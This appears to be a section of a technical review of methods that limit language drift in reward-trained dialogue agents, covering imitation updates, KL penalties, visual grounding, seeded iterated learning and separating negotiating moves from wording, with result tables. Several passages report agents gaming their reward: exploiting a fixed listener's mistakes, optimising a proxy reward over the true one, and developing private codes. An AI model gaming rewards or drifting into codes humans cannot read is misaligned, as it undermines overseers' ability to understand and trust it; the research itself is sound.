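The agent that chooses between an English wording and an odd one shows what this does. Suppose people always use the English wording, but the odd one earns $d$ more points. Lewis and colleagues used a step size of 0.1 for reward and 0.5 for imitation. If we ignore the discount and the sampling temperature, the expected change in the odd wording's logit over one cycle of five updates is

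$$0.4\,p_E\,p_O\,d - 0.5\,p_O$$

Here $p_E$ and $p_O$ are the current probabilities of the English and odd wordings. If the odd wording earns no extra points or one extra point, the change is always negative and the wording disappears. If it earns two extra points, the two forces balance when the agent uses it 37.5% of the time, and with five extra points they balance at 75%. Imitation therefore removes drift that adds little reward but only partly limits drift that adds a lot of reward.

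An imitation update makes the agent more likely to write what people wrote. Lu and colleagues point out that this amounts to reducing $D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$, where $Q$ is the human distribution and $P$ is the agent's. The update therefore mainly penalises the agent for losing phrasings that people use. A KL penalty normally uses $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ and mainly penalises phrasings that are unlikely under the reference model. For example, if people use two phrasings equally often and write a particular garbled message once in a million times, and the reference model matches these frequencies, the imitation update mainly penalises the agent for dropping one of the two phrasings, while the KL penalty mainly penalises it for writing the garbled message.

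| Agent | First phrasing | Second phrasing | Garbled message | $D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,P)$, as in imitation | $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q)$, as in a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly drops one phrasing | 99% | 1% | One in a million | 2.3 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Adds the garbled message | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.15 bits | 1.5 bits |

Imitation still discourages garbled text, though less strongly, because raising the probability of human phrasings lowers the probability of other text.

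Imitation updates should mainly limit structural drift, and they also train the agent to end its turns where people do. The human examples in the negotiation game include the division that the player entered, so they may limit semantic drift too. Imitation updates do less to prevent repeated demands. With the same four-to-one schedule, the word-by-word agent in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* still ended up with only five different replies.

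Imitation can also reduce reward. In the train-booking task in *Rethinking Action Spaces*, one imitation update per 100 reward updates was enough to turn strings of placeholders back into an ordinary offer to book a ticket, but it also lowered the success rate the agent could reach.

### Penalising text the reference model finds unlikely

With a KL penalty, the agent pays for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the supervised model it started from. Let $r(x)$ be the reward for message $x$. Training then maximises

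$$J(P) = \sum_x P(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where $Q$ is now the reference model and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. To find the best $P$, define a new distribution that multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$P^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,Q(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x Q(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

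Solving this for the reward gives $r(x) = \beta \ln\big(Z P^*(x)/Q(x)\big)$. If we put that into $J(P)$, the terms in $Q$ cancel and leave

$$J(P) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $P$. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $P = P^*$, so $P^*$ is the best policy.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as updating a belief. The reference model is the starting belief, and the reward is the evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the same account. *SuperHF* (2023) warns that without the penalty, a model can put all its probability on a single best sequence.

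The formula also shows what happens to two competing messages:

$$\frac{P^*(x)}{P^*(y)} = \frac{Q(x)}{Q(y)}\;e^{(r(x)-r(y))/\beta}$$

If both earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and they keep the proportions they had in the reference model. A reward for the deal alone may be the same for "I'd like the hats" and "hats hats me", but the agent is now penalized for using the second more often than the reference model did.

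Agents can still switch from English to a private code if it earns them more points. In the table below, the code earns one point more than every other message.

| $\beta$ | Code that the reference model uses 1% of the time | Code it uses once in a million times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2% |
| 0.05 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The code passes 50% when its extra reward exceeds about 4.6 times $\beta$ in the first case and 13.8 times $\beta$ in the second. A penalty therefore works better against gibberish, which starts out extremely unlikely, than against mildly odd phrases that the supervised model already sometimes produces.

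The penalty only partly limits semantic drift. A supervised negotiator receives its own item values as input, so it would rarely ask for hats when books are worth more to it, and penalizing departures from that model discourages the agent from starting to do so. But if only the listener's interpretation of a message changes, a penalty on the speaker's words is unaffected.

When training penalizes an agent for departing from a reference model, the best policy keeps that model's mix of lengths among messages with equal rewards. The penalty may do little to stop repetition within a message. Language models tend to give a repeated phrase a higher probability each time it recurs, so if the reference model does this too, the penalty for the tenth "to me" is much smaller than for the second.

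The same table contains the main argument for relaxing the penalty. If the private code were instead a clever counter-offer in perfect English that the supervised model would make one time in a million, the best policy at a $\beta$ of 0.5 would still almost never use it, although it earns a full point more. The penalty depends only on probability, so it can't distinguish a better bargaining strategy from worse English. An agent that has to find strategies people rarely use needs a weak penalty, or one that applies to wording but not to strategy.

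The formula describes the exact optimum, which training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit KL penalty increased the measured reward at a given distance from the reference model, but not the true reward it stood for. Stopping the training early did about as well. In negotiation, the score against a simulated partner similarly stands in for the score against people. In the picture game, a speaker that Lazaridou and colleagues trained with a KL penalty was still harder for people to understand than the captioning model it started from.

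KL penalties were already widely used to train language models in 2022, but not all recent bargaining agents are trained with one. In the two bargaining papers from April 2026, Liu and colleagues used no KL penalty, and Bergemann and colleagues used one with a weight as low as 0.005. If the formula held exactly, at that weight only 0.07 extra units of reward would make a message with a reference probability of one in a million the agent's most likely message.

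### Translating through English

Translation makes drift easier to measure because the correct meaning of each message is known. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela built a game in which one network translates a French sentence into English and a second translates that English into German. The researchers first trained each network on its own task with translated talks. They then trained the two together on captions for 30,000 images, using the French and German captions but not the English ones.

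The second network learned from the correct German sentence. The first learned with REINFORCE, and its reward was the log probability that the second network assigned to that sentence, $\log p_B(\text{German}\mid\text{message})$. This reward did not require the first network's message to be in English.

Lee and colleagues then tried two additions to the reward:

- **A language-model constraint** adds $\beta_{LM}\log p_{LM}(\text{message})$, which is higher for messages that resemble the text the language model learned from.
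- **Visual grounding** adds $\beta_{G}\log p_{G}(\text{image}\mid\text{message})$, which is higher when a separate network can match the message to the image that the original caption describes.

The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The English score shows how far the messages have drifted, and the German score shows how well the two agents perform their task.

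| Training on the captions | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second network only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both, translation reward alone | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with grounding | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both, with a language model of Wikipedia text | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, with a language model of image captions | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Both, with grounding and the Wikipedia model | 23.7 | 27.9 |
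| Both, with grounding and the caption model | 26.2 | 27.9 |

With the translation reward alone, the German score rose by 8 points while the English score fell by 15. One English message about an old man looking at a table repeated the word "table" many times and did not mention a man, yet the second network still produced the German word for "man".

The language-model constraint recovered most of the lost English, especially when the language model was trained on captions. Grounding alone recovered little, because a message can identify a picture without being grammatical. Adding grounding to the language-model constraint gained another one or two points.

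Those extra points reflect accuracy of meaning more than fluency. With the language model alone, the messages were slightly more probable as English than with both constraints, but further from the correct translation. The agent produced 17% of the reference verbs with neither constraint, 18% with the language model, and 26% with both. Without grounding, some agents also replaced one word with another. One used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions about children, a clear case of semantic drift. Lee and colleagues found no such swaps with both constraints.

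Neither constraint lowered the German score. The pair performed better when its English stayed closer to ordinary English, perhaps because the second network was originally trained on ordinary English. Limiting drift therefore doesn't necessarily reduce reward at the point where training usually stops, even though the best possible policy under such a limit can't earn more reward than the best policy without one.

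The first network's reward also included no incentive to end a message, so the network kept sending the same word. Lee and colleagues capped every message at the length of the French sentence, and all the figures above include that cap, but some repetition remained. The ratio of different words to all words within a sentence fell from 0.87 to 0.65 under the translation reward. It was 0.78 with the language model and 0.84 with both constraints. The total vocabulary grew from 2,867 words to 3,197 under the translation reward, so a count over the whole text would have missed the repetition.

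A language model can also introduce oddities. In one case, it made the agent overuse quotation marks, which are common in many text collections but rare in captions.

Since negotiations have no pictures, training could instead reward the agent when a frozen supervised model reads the conversation and correctly predicts the division that the players entered. The agent might then learn to exploit the frozen model's mistakes, as trained speakers did with a fixed listener in the picture game.

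### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues used the same translation game to test a method that needs neither pictures nor more human text. It borrows from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Seeded iterated learning repeats the following steps:

1. Copy the current pair of networks, called the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a limited time. Their language may begin to drift.
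3. Have the teacher that writes messages produce them for a set of training sentences, always picking the most likely next word.
4. Train the student writer to imitate those messages for a short time.
5. Train the student reader on the task with the new student writer held fixed, then start again with the new students.

In the translation game, the teachers trained for 4,000 steps per cycle, while the student writer imitated for 200 and the student reader trained for 300. The short imitation stage is meant to filter out irregular habits that a teacher has just acquired, because these are harder to learn from limited practice than regular patterns. In most cycles, a language model did assign higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

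The table shows each run at its best German score. Lu and colleagues passed the reader's error back through the message to the writer instead of using REINFORCE, and the language still drifted. "Mixed" training combines the task with imitation of the original human translations, at three weights.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Surprise of a language model (lower is more fluent) | Image matched correctly from the message |
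|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on the captions | 15.7 | 29.4 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Reader only | 22.0 | 29.4 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task alone | 27.1 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Task alone, length capped | 26.9 | 23.4 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
| Mixed, imitation weight 0.1 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Mixed, imitation weight 1 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Mixed, imitation weight 5 | 24.6 | 30.8 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
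| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning had the best German score and kept the English score where it started. It improved fluency but left image matching unchanged, so it seems to work mainly against structural drift while keeping meaning from getting worse. Mixed training with a weight of 1 came close on both languages and did slightly better on meaning. With a weight of 5, its German score was almost 3 points lower, which shows that too much imitation can hurt performance.

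Capping the length raised the English score by nearly 9 points but barely improved fluency. Surplus words alone lower a BLEU score, so part of that gain came from cutting them off. Without the cap, the drifted agent often ended its messages with a row of full stops, much like one of the negotiators in 2017.

People also compared pairs of English translations without knowing which method had produced them. When they could see the French, they preferred translations from seeded iterated learning to those from task training alone 88% of the time. They didn't show a statistically clear preference between seeded iterated learning and mixed training. Both methods still failed on rare words. For a picture of a man climbing a rock wall, the agent trained with seeded iterated learning wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad".

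The method also has to keep running. When Lu and colleagues stopped it and continued with ordinary task training, the quality of the agents' English immediately began to fall sharply.

In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found a weakness in each approach. When they trained for longer, the English score under mixed training collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 steps. Raising the imitation weight only delayed the collapse. When the score collapsed, the updates from the task and from imitation began to pull the writer's parameters in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues suspect the cause was a mismatch between the human text, which came from talks, and the captions in the task. Lewis and colleagues' human dialogues came from the negotiation game itself, so their agents may have been less exposed to this problem.

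The agent trained with seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but it gave human translations a lower probability than the agent from mixed training did. It wrote fluent sentences but had lost some of the phrasings people use, and training an agent to imitate human text penalises missing phrasings most.

The combined method, supervised seeded iterated learning, adds the human translations to the teachers' training and has the students imitate only the teachers. It avoided the collapse, matched the other methods on German and finished with the highest English score. It gave human translations a higher probability than seeded iterated learning did, but a lower one than mixed training did. Adding the human translations to the students' imitation stage instead worked less well and was very sensitive to the mixing proportions.

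Lu and colleagues left dialogue tasks for future work, so these results may not apply to bargaining. Translation agents share a goal and send one message per sentence, while negotiators exchange many messages and may gain by withholding information. Having the teacher always pick the most likely word could also be a drawback, because a supervised negotiator's most likely word is often "deal".

The first paper also tested a KL penalty, which did worse than no constraint on both languages. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the part of the penalty that rewards unpredictable messages. But the penalty was relative to a general model of image captions that was not given the French sentence, so it pulled every message towards a generic caption. The result is weak evidence about a penalty relative to the agent's own starting model, which takes the French sentence into account.

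### Letting the reward choose only the move

The methods described so far use the reward to train the network that writes the messages, then try to limit the language drift this causes. Three papers from 2017 to 2019 instead split the negotiator into a part that chooses what to propose and a part that puts that choice into words. The reward is used to train only the first part.

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) explicitly separates choosing a negotiating move from wording it. Hand-written rules reduce each incoming message to a rough label, such as a proposal at $150. A network called the manager picks the label for the reply. The system then retrieves a human-written sentence that fits both the label and the conversation, and fills in the new price or items. Training for reward can't damage the grammar, because people wrote the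 sentence patterns.

They tested the system on *Deal or No Deal?* and on a new dataset of 6,682 dialogues about goods listed on Craigslist. In both, the partner stayed fixed and training included no rounds of imitation. After negotiating with an agent, people rated from 1 to 5 whether it showed reasonable human behaviour. The table gives the results for *Deal or No Deal?*, where "labels" means the divided system.

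| Agent | Human-likeness | Its score against people | Agreement | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 4.6 | 5.5 | 78% | 5.8 |
| Words, imitation only | 3.8 | 4.7 | 70% | 5.0 |
| Labels, imitation only | 3.2 | 5.2 | 67% | 7.0 |
| Words, rewarded for its own points | 1.7 | 2.9 | 33% | 10.4 |
| Labels, rewarded for its own points | 2.8 | 3.3 | 38% | 9.5 |
| Labels, imitation plus hand-written rules | 4.2 | 5.2 | 72% | 8.0 |

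The agent in the fourth row had a fixed partner, but it still learned to pick an offer and keep sending the same line, such as "i need the ball". Evidently, a fixed partner doesn't prevent repetition when nothing else restrains the agent. On Craigslist, the three most common sentences made up 82% of everything the equivalent agent wrote.

Choosing labels made the rewarded agent seem more human, but it still refused to concede, and most people left without a deal. Both rewarded agents had learned to rely on a simulated partner that gives in. He et al. got much better results without reward training, using a rule that made the agent concede a little in a disagreement.

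Some agents were also rewarded for longer dialogues. On Craigslist, the word-based agent repeated stock sentences until its partner submitted a price, while the label-based agent asked more questions and put off making a formal offer. The label-based agent could change only its moves, so it had to fill the extra turns with moves people make.

Yarats and Lewis replaced the hand-written labels with codes that the network learns for itself. A message's code has to help predict the next message and the likely deal, but it doesn't have to reproduce the message's words, so "i want the hat" and "i need the hat . you can have all the books and the balls" can share a code. A second network learns to turn codes into sentences, and the reward then updates only the choice of code.

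People rated these agents' language from 1 to 5 across 1,415 dialogues, which also included negotiations between two people.

| Agent | Score against people | Language rating | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word, imitation only | 5.30 | 3.56 | 3.96 |
| Word by word, after reward training | 6.01 | 3.52 | 3.99 |
| Codes, imitation only | 5.42 | 3.68 | 3.07 |
| Codes, after reward training | 6.26 | 3.60 | 6.52 |
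| A person | 6.64 | 3.85 | 6.36 |

Reward training raised both agents' scores and barely changed their language ratings. The coded agent did better on both measures, but its language rating was only about a tenth of a point higher, so the ratings alone aren't strong evidence for codes. The earlier counts of repeated messages are stronger. After reward training, the coded agent's negotiations with people also became about as long as those between two people.

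*Rethinking Action Spaces* also used learned codes, and trained its coded agents on reward without imitation. In the negotiation game, the best coded agent earned slightly less than the word-by-word agent but drifted less and kept far more variety. The coded agent's perplexity still rose from 5.35 to 6.14. The network that writes its sentences hadn't changed, so the rise must have come from choosing different codes, which means the agent's bargaining changed more than its English did.

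In the train-booking task, the coded agent stayed closer to human language without losing any reward. Both agents reached a success rate of 79%, but the coded agent's perplexity rose only from 4.05 to 5.22, while the word-by-word agent's more than quadrupled. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human replies, fell from 19.1 to 12.8 for the coded agent and to 1.4 for the word-by-word agent.

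Reward training was unstable when the codes were points in a continuous space instead of a fixed set of options. The suspected reason is that the agent moved into regions that imitation had never covered, where the sentence-writing network could produce anything. Freezing that network therefore keeps its output in human language only for codes like those it learned from.

Separating moves from wording limits structural drift most directly, but it can't guarantee that a code keeps its meaning. If the partner were also learning, the two agents could give a code a private meaning while still writing good English. The agents in He et al. and in *Rethinking Action Spaces* trained against a fixed partner, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

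The language-model negotiators of April 2026 separate only the formal price from the rest of the message. The same model writes both parts, and the reward still updates that model.
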